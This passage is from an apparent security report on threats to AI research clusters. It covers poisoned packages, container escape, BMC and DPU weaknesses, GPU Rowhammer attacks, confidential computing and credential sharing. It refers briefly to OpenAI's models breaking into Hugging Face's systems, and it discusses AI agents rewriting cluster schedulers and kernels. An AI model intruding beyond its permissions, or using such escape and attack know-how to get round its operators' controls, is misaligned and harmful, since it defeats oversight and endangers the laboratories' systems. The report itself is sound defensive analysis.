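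Seven months is far longer than most malicious packages stay available. Thousands of people download a popular package, and security companies scan new releases for malware, so somebody usually notices a malicious one within hours. Only the owner watches an exposed research cluster, where GPUs running at full power look normal.

### What researchers' code looked like in 2023

The largest public study of how careful researchers are with these things is NVIDIA's 2023 study of code on Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. NVIDIA's security team examined about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that users had run there between April 2020 and August 2023. One automated tool searched for passwords and keys, and the team counted only those the tool confirmed still worked. Another tool applied 162 rules that look for risky patterns in code.

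The team found more than 140 different working credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub written directly into public code. It also found over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through common data libraries. Researchers had directly imported ONNX, a safer model format, only nine times. Some researchers had misspelled package names, such as "panda" for "pandas". Attackers register names like these on PyPI and wait for somebody to mistype an install command.

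The 140 credentials amount to only about one for every 25,000 of the 3.5 million files, but they are still worrying because a single working key may give access to an entire cloud account. The pickle figure is harder to interpret. Loading a pickle file is dangerous only if an attacker could have written or altered it, and most competitors were probably loading files they had saved themselves. NVIDIA found no case where anyone loaded a model or object from a source that would have been easy to hijack. The comparison with ONNX also exaggerates the problem a little, since people mostly use ONNX to move finished models between systems, which competitors have less need to do.

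NVIDIA acknowledged other limits. All the code came from Kaggle, whose competitions reward speed and accuracy. Many of the files were successive versions of one another, so the counts can't be used to work out what share of researchers had these problems. The tools could find only what their rules covered, and probably only some of the findings were exploitable. But a smaller check of more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub found the same kinds of problems, including passwords in the code, which suggests that the habits weren't limited to Kaggle.

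The study is dated, since it predates PyTorch's safer default and the AI assistants that write much of today's research code. NVIDIA's explanation for the results is less dated. It suspected that researchers didn't think of themselves as targets because they weren't running production services. Kaggle also ran every notebook in a temporary, isolated environment, so a mistake there did little harm, but the same mistake on a laboratory's cluster may do more.

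### Illustration: 300 packages

Suppose an experiment uses 300 packages, counting indirect dependencies. Suppose also that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a malicious release that reaches the laboratory, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one malicious release in a year is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. Different teams use different packages, so the laboratory as a whole does worse. If its teams use 3,000 packages between them, the yearly chance is about 26%.

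Many packages share maintainers, build services or tools, so their risks are not independent. Suppose the 300 packages come from 30 projects with ten packages each, and an attacker who takes over a project poisons all ten. If each package still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being poisoned in a year, the yearly chance of an attack drops to about 0.3%, but each attack brings ten malicious packages. The average is 0.03 malicious packages a year in both cases. For a given risk per package, assuming independence makes attacks look more frequent and smaller than they are.

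The assumption also leaves out that one attack makes the next more likely. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing credentials from developers' machines, and attackers use them to poison the packages those developers maintain. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 from a month with few attacks is no use in the week after a popular package is compromised.

The risk also varies between packages. LiteLLM had malicious releases in both March and October 2026. If five of the 300 packages were similarly attractive targets, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a malicious release per year, the chance of at least one among those five would be almost 10% a year, about three times the original estimate for all 300.

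A laboratory's chance of installing a malicious release depends on how often it installs the newest version of a package. According to PyPI's timeline, the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A researcher who installs the newest version once a month, at a random time, has roughly a 1 in 280 chance of doing so in a period that short. Meta's larger cluster ran 7,200 jobs a day. If 1% of the jobs on a cluster that busy installed the newest version when they started, about eight would install the malicious one.

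### From a security scanner to a training-data company

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code for weaknesses. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and through it they obtained a token for publishing to PyPI. They then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords and credentials for several cloud services, and sent what it found to a server that had a name similar to LiteLLM's but did not belong to its developers.

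Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM gave the duration as about 40 minutes. VentureBeat (2026) repeated this figure and counted nearly 47,000 downloads. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over the 2 hours and 32 minutes. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would allow only about 68,000 installs of any version, too few to match PyPI's count. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the index and can see the download records. Not every download means a separate victim, though, because one automated system can fetch the same package many times a day.

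PyPI used the same arithmetic to estimate how many users were exposed. About 260,000 installs would normally take place in 2 hours and 32 minutes, so 40–50% of installs must have been taking the newest version. The first user reported the malware after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked it 1 hour and 12 minutes later. That is fast for a public index, but it does little to protect somebody who installs the newest version every few minutes.

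The victims included Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories. According to VentureBeat, the attackers took four terabytes of data, including references to Meta's training methods, and Meta suspended its partnership with Mercor indefinitely. These details deserve some caution because they come from a press account, not from Mercor or Meta, and the article's figures for LiteLLM conflict with PyPI's. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from the LiteLLM breach had appeared online in a leak involving more than 2,500 organisations. If VentureBeat is right about Mercor, a laboratory can lose research secrets when one of its suppliers installs a compromised package, even if the laboratory never installed that package itself.

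### The attack that reached OpenAI

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. They are distributed through npm, JavaScript's counterpart to PyPI. AI laboratories train models mostly in Python, but their staff also build websites and internal tools, often in JavaScript.

TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack of May 11, 2026 to three weaknesses, all of which the attacker needed. An automated check built and ran code that outsiders proposed in order to measure its size. The check shared a file cache with the release process, so the attacker's code could leave altered files there. When a maintainer accepted someone else's harmless fix about eight hours later, the release process started and ran the altered files. The attacker's code then took a short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory. Within six minutes, 84 malicious versions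 of 42 packages were on npm.

The same kind of shared cache had already let attackers into Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) advised developers to avoid both shared caches in their release processes and the type of automated check that TanStack was still using 17 months later. TanStack admitted that it had never audited those checks, although the danger was well known. The Ultralytics attack did less damage. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024) that four malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours in total and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The attackers could have used the same access to look for credentials.

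The TanStack malware did look for them, and it ran as soon as somebody installed an affected package. It also spread itself by republishing any other packages that its victim maintained. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. But npm doesn't normally let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove the malicious versions, and people could still install them for hours. More than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI had malicious versions by the end, according to LiteLLM, which wasn't affected this time. One was the AI company Mistral's Python library. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that package describes a release that Mistral never made, with hidden code that ran on Linux machines when a program imported the library.

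At OpenAI, the malware got onto two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a limited amount of credential material was stolen from the internal code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so it replaced them, and Mac users had to update their apps by June 12. OpenAI had been rolling out settings that would have stopped the download by refusing very new packages, but they hadn't reached these two devices.

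OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems, customer data or intellectual property. This is OpenAI's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm. The two devices were part of its corporate network, and it didn't report any intrusion into a research cluster. So the incident is good evidence that a poisoned package can get into a leading AI laboratory and take credentials, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier model this way.

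The software company Grafana Labs fared worse, although it reacted quickly. The malicious code first ran on its build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first package appeared. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that staff replaced the credentials they believed were exposed but missed one. Three days later, somebody used it to start copying all the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The attack did not affect customer production systems, but the company froze all non-critical code changes for about eight days while staff scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering.

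A freeze like that should be weighed against the delays that security controls cause. If a laboratory ran experiments at its usual pace until an attack and then stopped for eight days, it would lose about as much time as if it had waited an hour and a half every working day for a month and a half. Eight calendar days include at most six working days, or 48 working hours, which is 1.5 hours a day over 32 working days.

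### Why valid provenance did not help

Every malicious TanStack package had valid provenance. VentureBeat explains that the packages came from the correct repository, through the correct release process, with a genuine credential. A system like Google's release gate would have accepted that part of the record. Provenance shows where and how a program was built, not whether it is harmless, and here the attacker's code was running inside the process that produced the records.

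The Ultralytics attack had already shown this limit. The company's chief executive said the attackers had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security firm that helped build the system, replied that the packages had valid records and that the project's own insecure build process was to blame, as Socket reported. Either way, a researcher would have seen a valid signature on a malicious package.

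Provenance does stop some attacks, depending on how the attacker publishes:

| Malicious releases | How the attackers published them | Would requiring provenance have blocked them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024, first releases | Through the project's own build process | No, the records were valid |
| Ultralytics, December 2024, later releases | With an old token that nobody had revoked | Yes, they had no records |
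| LiteLLM, March 2026 | With a stolen token, outside the release process | Yes, but LiteLLM's genuine releases would have needed records too |
| TanStack, May 2026 | From inside the release process | No, the records were valid |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Through the project's own release pipeline | Probably not, since the pipeline signed the release |

Provenance also speeds up investigations. In the Ultralytics case, PyPI could tell from provenance records that the first malicious releases had come through the build process, which meant the attackers had altered either the source code or the build. The later releases had no matching records, which suggested a stolen token. Without the records, investigators would have had many more explanations to consider while people were still installing the package.

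LiteLLM's second compromise is perhaps the most discouraging of the five, because its developers had tightened their release process after March. By LiteLLM's own account, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version on October 21. The attack started with a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) adds that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person to approve each release doesn't protect users if an attacker can act as both people.

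## How do drivers, firmware and new chips add to the risk?

A malicious package can take over a whole machine only by exploiting a weakness beneath the container, in software or hardware with far more privilege than the researcher's job. Research clusters are more exposed to this than most data centres because they run newer chips and newer low-level software. Operators usually clean up a compromised host (the machine that runs the containers) by erasing its disk and reinstalling the operating system, but this can miss malicious code in several of the parts described below, which store their software elsewhere.

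| Layer | What it does | Privilege | What a flaw can expose | Does reinstalling the host remove an intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU container toolkit | Makes the host's GPUs usable inside a container | Runs partly as root, the administrator account that can change anything in the operating system | The host and every container on it | Usually |
| Kernel and drivers | Control memory, files and devices | Complete control of the operating system | The host and every container on it | Usually |
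| Management controller (BMC) | Lets operators restart, repair and update a server remotely | Works outside the operating system, even when the server is off | The server, whatever operating system it runs | No |
| Network card with its own processor (DPU) | Handles network traffic and firewall rules | Sits between the host and the network | Traffic, and the rules that keep tenants apart | No |
| InfiniBand fabric | Connects machines at very high speed | Determines which machines can reach each other | Other teams' or customers' machines | No, its settings are in switches and control software |
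| Accelerator | Does the arithmetic of training | Holds weights and data, and can reach some of the host's memory | Weights, data and sometimes the host | Not if the intruder has changed its firmware |

Reinstalling usually works for the top two layers, but it can fail because an intruder who controls the kernel may have changed another part's firmware before the reinstall.

### Escaping from a container

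The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has to make changes on the host that a container can't make, so part of it runs as root before the researcher's program starts. In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in this step and named it NVIDIAScape. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* lists it as CVE-2025-23266, its number in the public catalogue of known flaws, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The part of the toolkit that runs as root accepted settings chosen by whoever made the container image, so a malicious image could run its own code as root on the host. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), warned that attackers might read or tamper with data.

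NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, but some GPU clouds were still running older versions a year later. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report that on several providers' systems a test container used this flaw to gain root on its host, which was itself a virtual machine. The testers did not reach the physical server or try to. They concluded that platforms that put every container inside a virtual machine are much more secure than those that rely on containers alone.

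Other components were out of date too. One low-rated provider failed all four version checks shown in the article, which covered CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs), two programs that run containers, and network-card firmware. Even Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, had a GPU driver older than the recommended minimum. Drivers matter for security because they run inside the kernel and accept requests from every program that uses a GPU. Training jobs need the GPU driver, so an operator can't block their access to it the way they could switch off an unneeded service.

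SemiAnalysis sells research about these companies, and its article promotes the firm's ratings and testing tool. The sample isn't random because it includes only providers that gave the firm a cluster to test, and the article doesn't include the number that failed each check. The article is good evidence that these weaknesses exist at working GPU clouds, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Computers inside the server

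A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on a server's main circuit board. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* describes BMC firmware as outside the operating system's control, with full access to the server's resources. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, warns that an intruder in a BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

Attackers already exploit these controllers. In March 2025, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 became public in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software. It let attackers bypass the login. The US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, says it was the first BMC flaw on that list. In 2019, Eclypsium had shown that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a rented server after one customer left and affect the next.

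The first patch for a BMC flaw doesn't always fix it. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro told customers about a flaw that let attackers install altered firmware despite the signature check. A researcher at NVIDIA had found it, and SecurityWeek reported that such an update could give lasting control of both the BMC and the operating system. The security company Binarly then got around Supermicro's fix, and Supermicro issued another in September. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes another flaw, left by an incomplete second fix. An attacker would still need administrator access, or would have to trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware. But by the time *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounted these events, an operator who had installed every fix promptly could have been exposed for a year.

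Many new clusters also contain data processing units, or DPUs. NVIDIA's BlueField DPU looks like a network card but has its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Cloud providers use it to run firewall rules and keep each tenant's traffic separate. Because the rules run on the card, a tenant who controls the host shouldn't be able to change them.

By default, a host's administrator can access its BlueField DPU. This is reasonable if the administrator works for the company that owns the server, but GPU clouds often give the tenant root on a whole physical machine. The tenant can then reach the controls that are supposed to confine it. Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers and found at least one host with this access open. Changes to the DPU's software also survive when the provider reinstalls the host for its next customer. Providers can choose a stricter setting that blocks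 access from the host, and reinstall the DPU's software between tenants.

### The network between machines

In large training jobs, GPUs in different machines constantly exchange results. Many clusters connect them with InfiniBand, a type of network that supports remote direct memory access. This lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without either kernel handling the data. It saves time, but most of the traffic also bypasses any firewall or monitoring tool in the kernel, so the network itself has to keep tenants apart.

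On an InfiniBand network, machines with different partition keys can't normally see each other, and a management key stops an unauthorised machine from changing the network's configuration. On one provider's cluster, SemiAnalysis found a new partition for its own machines, but the default partition was still active. The testers could list 532 machine names and endpoints, including other customers', and did not probe further. Seeing a machine's name is much less serious than reading its memory, but the list would help an attacker choose a target.

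This test seems to date from November 2025, before the main round of tests. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase the sentence about the visible endpoints, saying that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. On another cluster, the testers' four machines couldn't reach one another properly but could discover 80 machines on the network. The provider had not set a management key, which it blamed on the rush to hand over the cluster.

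These mistakes would be less dangerous if other protections were in place. Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake can immediately expose another tenant. One provider's monitoring system, for example, separated customers' data only on the screen. Anyone with the access key behind the display could read measurements and logs from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The testers saw project names and how busy the GPUs were, which could reveal a lot about a laboratory's plans.

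Another provider's customers shared the central controls of Kubernetes, a system that assigns containers to machines. The software was more than two years old, and every machine had a management service on a public internet address. In an afternoon, SemiAnalysis built a demonstration that ran code in another customer's environment, using its own second account as the target. The provider fixed the problem over the following months, mainly by upgrading.

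Frontier laboratories may avoid the worst of this because, according to Nanos and colleagues, they usually rent whole physical clusters and give the provider only read access to its own systems. A small company or university group is more likely to share machines with strangers. But teams inside a large laboratory also share a cluster, and the laboratory has to configure the same keys and DPUs to keep them apart.

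### Why research gets new hardware first

A laboratory has a strong reason to use a faster chip as soon as it can, and researchers can usually tolerate crashes better than customers can. The first machines therefore often go to researchers who are still working out how to train on them. The new chips' drivers and firmware have had few users, so fewer people have had a chance to find the flaws.

Making programs faster also leads researchers to work closer to the hardware. An engineer may write custom programs, called kernels, to get more speed from a new chip. These run on the GPU and are separate from the operating system's kernel, but they may call driver functions that few other programs use. The engineer may also need root access to read the chip's internal counters, change its clock speed or try another driver. Direct memory access between machines can make a training run much faster,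 so turning it off for security would lose much of the speed the cluster was built to provide.

New hardware may also force changes to code that protects the whole cluster. *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a laboratory where huge numbers of AI agents do the research. In the safer case, the agents submit jobs as human researchers do and can't change the systems that run those jobs. In the more dangerous case, they also rewrite the job scheduler, the operating-system kernel and the drivers that connect GPUs. The essay gives new hardware as one reason to expect the dangerous case. Makers of networking equipment are changing it quickly to suit AI training, and some routers now let customers program them, even to add up results from several GPUs. This requires new code, and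 a mistake in it could affect every job whose traffic passes through the router.

NVIDIA's chips provide some support for this argument. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security features in NVIDIA's H100 GPU, found signs that the next generation moved part of the secure start-up process from one internal processor to another. An outside expert who had checked the old process would have to check the new one as well.

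It is less clear how much security-critical code has to change. Redwood Research guesses that most improvements in training efficiency will come from other code, such as GPU programs and model designs, but says it is unsure about the overall outcome. A laboratory can also have a small team write and review the low-level code for a new chip while everyone else uses the result. But according to the essay, review doesn't solve the problem that jobs sharing a processor or memory can sometimes leak information to each other through small changes in timing. Preventing this means leaving some of the shared hardware idle, which conflicts with researchers' constant demand for more GPU time.

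### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Jobs that share a GPU can sometimes alter each other's data as well as spy on it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in tightly packed rows. Activating a row many times in quick succession can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write. This attack, called Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

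In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make the attack work on a separate GPU. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked. A single flip can ruin a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent that sets the number's size. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. One flip of this kind cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to about 0.1%. The most accurate of them fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in less important bits made almost no difference.

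The attack needed favourable conditions. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the victim's software reused freed memory immediately, which let the attacker influence where the weights were stored. The card's error correction was also off. Turning it on stopped the attack, because it repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory. It also slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which Lin and colleagues considered reasonable.

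Error correction was enough for only about a year. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger version of the attack. On the A6000, it produced about 7,200 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer had, and on the related A5000, more than 23,500 times as many. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than the error correction can repair.

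An ordinary program on an A6000 could now gain root on the host even with error correction switched on and no other tenant on the GPU. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt work could cause an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it.

The 2026 attack worked on four older GDDR6 cards, but Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on GPUs with HBM, the stacked memory in chips such as the H100. The results therefore don't show that anyone could attack a frontier training cluster this way. The immediate danger is to workstations and cheaper rented GPUs, where researchers may develop code before moving it to a larger cluster. Still, the attack went from eight flips to control of the host in little more than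 a year, so it would be unwise to assume that HBM is immune.

### What confidential computing can and can't protect

A laboratory that rents machines may also worry about the people who operate them. Confidential computing makes it very hard for the operator to read the data in a customer's job. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that the host's software never receives. The GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory, and data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU. Before sending any secrets, the customer can check an attestation, a hardware-signed report of the software and firmware that the hardware is running.

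These protections don't stop a malicious grading tool, because it runs inside the protected virtual machine beside the researcher's own code and sees the same unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues write more generally that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

A study of the H100 found limits in NVIDIA's protections against a hostile operator. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to one of the GPU's control processors, but leaves some of the accompanying information readable. The operator could use that information to follow the job's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The host could also read values from 1,042 of the GPU's roughly four million control fields, and outsiders can't tell what most of these do because much of the design is secret. The protections don't cover an operator stopping the job or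 sophisticated physical attacks on the chip.

Physical access also lets attackers steal secret keys. SecurityWeek reported that in the TEE.fail attack, researchers recovered keys by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. With the keys that sign attestations, an attacker could run a customer's AI job without protection while the attestation still looked valid. Intel (2025) treats this kind of physical attack as outside the scope of its technology's protections, so customers still have to trust the data centre's physical security.

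Slower training used to be a serious obstacle to protecting GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured training on four GPUs protected by a trusted execution environment (TEE). On average, training took 8.68 times as long as it did without protection, and about three times as long after tuning.

Newer chips do much better within a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. Training usually took 10–13% longer with it on, which would add 17 to 22 hours to a week-long run. The slowdown rose to 24% with an 8-bit number format that normally speeds up training. Answering users' requests with a trained model was only 1–3% slower after careful tuning, but 30–40% slower with standard software.

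The arithmetic is hardly affected. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 GPU multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but served a language model 13–27% more slowly. Most of the delay came from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Loading one large model took 287 seconds with the standard method and 8.4 seconds with their rewritten loader. Both pairs of researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing. Most of the B300 results come from single runs, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

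Neither study measured training across several servers, where research is likely to suffer most. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the network card and GPU memory, so data has to pass through the processor on an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. An ordinary 400-gigabit network link can carry 50 gigabytes a second, so this detour could leave four-fifths of its capacity unused. Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of GPU programs, because the measurements might leak secrets. An engineer tuning a program for a new chip would lose one of the most useful tools.

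Yin and Wang also point out that on B300 servers, the operator runs the software that sets up the connections between GPUs, and the customer can't verify that software through attestation. For now, confidential computing suits a finished model, or training on one server, better than an experiment on 32 machines.

### Illustration: when to install an update

Many of these flaws have fixes, but installing a new driver or kernel usually means clearing a machine of jobs and restarting it. Taking a cluster of 10,000 GPUs out of service for two hours idles 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 of capacity at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Interrupted jobs also lose the work done since their last checkpoint. If every job saves a checkpoint hourly, the average loss is half an hour, worth another $10,000 across the cluster. The operators could let running jobs finish first, but a week-long run might delay the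 update for days while other machines sit idle.

This is a small loss for a cluster of that size. At the same price, its capacity is worth about $175 million a year, so a $50,000 update every month would use about 0.3% of it. An update that breaks something is a bigger worry, because two days without the cluster would idle $960,000 of capacity. If one update in 20 failed this way, it would add an average of $48,000 to the loss per update, nearly as much as the planned interruption.

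Rolling updates reduce this risk. If the operators update 200 GPUs at a time and each group takes two hours, the whole cluster takes 100 hours, a little over four days. The idle time still adds up to 20,000 GPU-hours, but 98% of the cluster stays available throughout, and a faulty update affects only 200 GPUs if the operators notice it early. However, the last machines stay vulnerable for four days longer, and researchers may get confusing results if they compare runs on old and new drivers.

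Rolling updates work well for forty-minute experiments but badly for very large jobs. A run on 8,000 of the GPUs would be interrupted 40 times, because 40 of the 50 update groups would include its machines. If each interruption set it back half an hour, the run would lose $320,000 of GPU time, eight times the $40,000 cost of updating everything at once. To reduce the loss, the operators could save a checkpoint just before each interruption, or pause the run once and update all its machines together. They could also keep some updated machines in reserve and swap them in whenever the run stops by itself, which would probably happen often, judging by the failure rate of large jobs on Meta's clusters.

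Only a few of the providers that SemiAnalysis tested had an automatic system for following security announcements. Most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. On a monthly cycle, a fix waits about two weeks on average. An extra update of the whole cluster would avoid most of that wait and cost about $50,000. If the theft of an unreleased model would cost the laboratory $100 million, the extra update is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by more than 1 in 2,000. A driver flaw that gives root to any container would probably justify the extra update on a cluster where researchers install packages every day without reading the code. The fix for a BMC flaw that an attacker can reach only through a well-protected management network might be able to wait for the next scheduled update.

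## How far can one compromised job spread?

Suppose the grading tool in the arithmetic experiment is malicious. At first it can do only what the researcher's job can do, inside one container on one machine. Its blast radius is everything it can harm from there, including anything it reaches through lateral movement, which means moving from one machine or account to others. The size of the blast radius depends mostly on what the cluster's jobs share.

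### What jobs share

The researcher's job needs some access to the cluster's shared storage. The simplest arrangement gives every job access to all of it, which lets the grading tool read every team's checkpoints. If the tool can also write there, it can replace a file that another job will load. A replaced pickle checkpoint could then run the attacker's code in a colleague's job, even if the two machines have no network connection.

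An attacker with stolen credentials can reach systems outside the cluster. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes weaknesses that IBM's testing team has used, with permission, to break into clients' training environments. Notebooks can contain passwords in plain text, and the machines that run training code frequently hold credentials for model stores and company databases. In one scenario, a password in one notebook gave the team access to the server that stored the client's models. These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often laboratories make the same mistakes.

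The programs that manage a cluster have accounts too, and an operator in a hurry may give them far more permission than they need. Hugging Face had this problem when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026 (described below). According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, several Hugging Face clusters shared one credential with full administrator rights, and an intruder who obtained it controlled two clusters within a second.

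Support services connect otherwise unrelated jobs. A package mirror, for example, is an internal server that fetches and stores outside software so that jobs don't have to contact the internet. Nearly every job needs it, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to change what all of them install. The scheduler, the store of container images and the monitoring system carry similar risks.

Finally, machines on an open internal network can all contact each other. On a cluster of 100 machines, an intruder on one can try to attack the other 99. If the operators divide the cluster into groups of ten, which is called segmentation, the intruder can reach only nine others. Segmentation is awkward for research because a job on 32 machines doesn't fit into a group of ten, so the operators need a system that redraws the groups whenever a large job starts.

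### Illustration: one credential or a hundred

Suppose a cluster runs 100 jobs a day, each lasting a day, and each job keeps its data and checkpoints in its own folder. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into each job, independently of the others.

The operators could give all the jobs one credential that opens every folder. Or they could have a program issue each job its own credential, which opens only that job's folder and expires after an hour unless the job renews it.

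| | One shared credential | One short-lived credential per job |
|---|---|---|
| Folders that an intruder in one job can open | 100 | 1 |
| Chance per day that an intruder can open a particular researcher's folder | About 1% | 0.01% |
| Average number of folders exposed per day | About 1 | 0.01 |
| Jobs affected if the operators cancel the stolen credential | 100 | 1 |

When 100 jobs share a credential, a researcher's own caution does almost nothing to protect her folder. Even if she never installs an outside package, an intruder in any of the other 99 jobs can open it.

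The difference grows with the size of the cluster. If there are n jobs and an attacker has a chance p of getting into each, the average number of folders exposed per day with a shared credential is

n × (1 − (1 − p)^n) ≈ n²p,

as long as np is small. With separate credentials it is only np. Doubling the cluster to 200 jobs therefore raises the average from about 1 to about 4 with a shared credential, but only from 0.01 to 0.02 with separate ones.

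The expiry time matters most when nobody notices the theft. If the operators change the shared credential every 90 days and an attacker copies it on the first day, the attacker can open the folders of about 9,000 jobs before the credential stops working. A stolen one-hour credential is useless after an hour, unless malicious code is still running inside the job and can renew it. In that case, a week-long training run could stay exposed all week.

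Separate credentials also help responders. If 100 jobs share one credential, cancelling it would interrupt all of them, so staff may hesitate until they are sure something is wrong. They also can't tell from the storage system's records which job the intruder used, because all 100 appear there as the same user.

The hundredfold improvement applies only to resources that only one job uses. Suppose 20 of the 100 jobs are experiments on the same unreleased model. Each of those jobs needs permission to read the model, so an intruder in any of them can copy it. Separate credentials reduce the daily chance that an intruder can copy the model from about 1% to 0.2%, which is only a fivefold improvement for what is probably the most valuable file on the cluster.

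An intruder who escapes from a container can also take the credentials of the other jobs on that machine. If eight single-GPU jobs share the machine, the intruder can reach eight folders. An attacker who takes over the program that issues the credentials may again be able to open all 100.

A program issues these credentials, so researchers don't have to wait for them. But researchers need extra permission to read a colleague's results. If getting it takes days, somebody will probably ask the operators to open a folder to the whole team, and after enough such requests the separate credentials will protect very little.

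### The intern at ByteDance

Some people who attack a cluster have permission to use it. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to a statement quoted by Futurism. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August. According to the South China Morning Post, it had also reported the intern to the intern's university and to industry associations.

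Many claims about the case went further than this. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* describes online rumours that the intern was unhappy with how the team divided its resources, inserted broken code and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. TechNode (2024) quotes a claim that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated but didn't publish its own. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless states $10 million in damages as fact.

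The larger figures are possible but would require a long disruption. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs cost $384,000 a day, so the intern would have had to make all 8,000 useless for about 26 days to waste $10 million of computing. ByteDance has an interest in making the damage look small, so the true figure remains unknown.

Perimeter defences, such as firewalls and login checks, are meant to keep outsiders out, so they do little against an intern whose work includes running code on the system. Encrypting connections or blocking outbound traffic wouldn't help much either, because a saboteur doesn't need to send anything out. How much damage the intern could do depends mainly on whether one team member can alter another's code, data or running jobs.

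Sabotage is also hard to recognise in research. If a customer-facing service starts giving wrong answers, staff can compare it with the previous version, but a researcher whose model trains badly may reasonably conclude that her idea was bad. Research jobs also crash often, so crashes caused by sabotage are easy to miss. Records of who changed which file would help, but only if people have separate accounts and can't edit the records.

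ByteDance said the sabotage had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. If so, the damage was limited to one team's research. That could mean ByteDance had separated its projects well, or only that the intern didn't try to reach the others.

### Four choices in OpenAI's research environment

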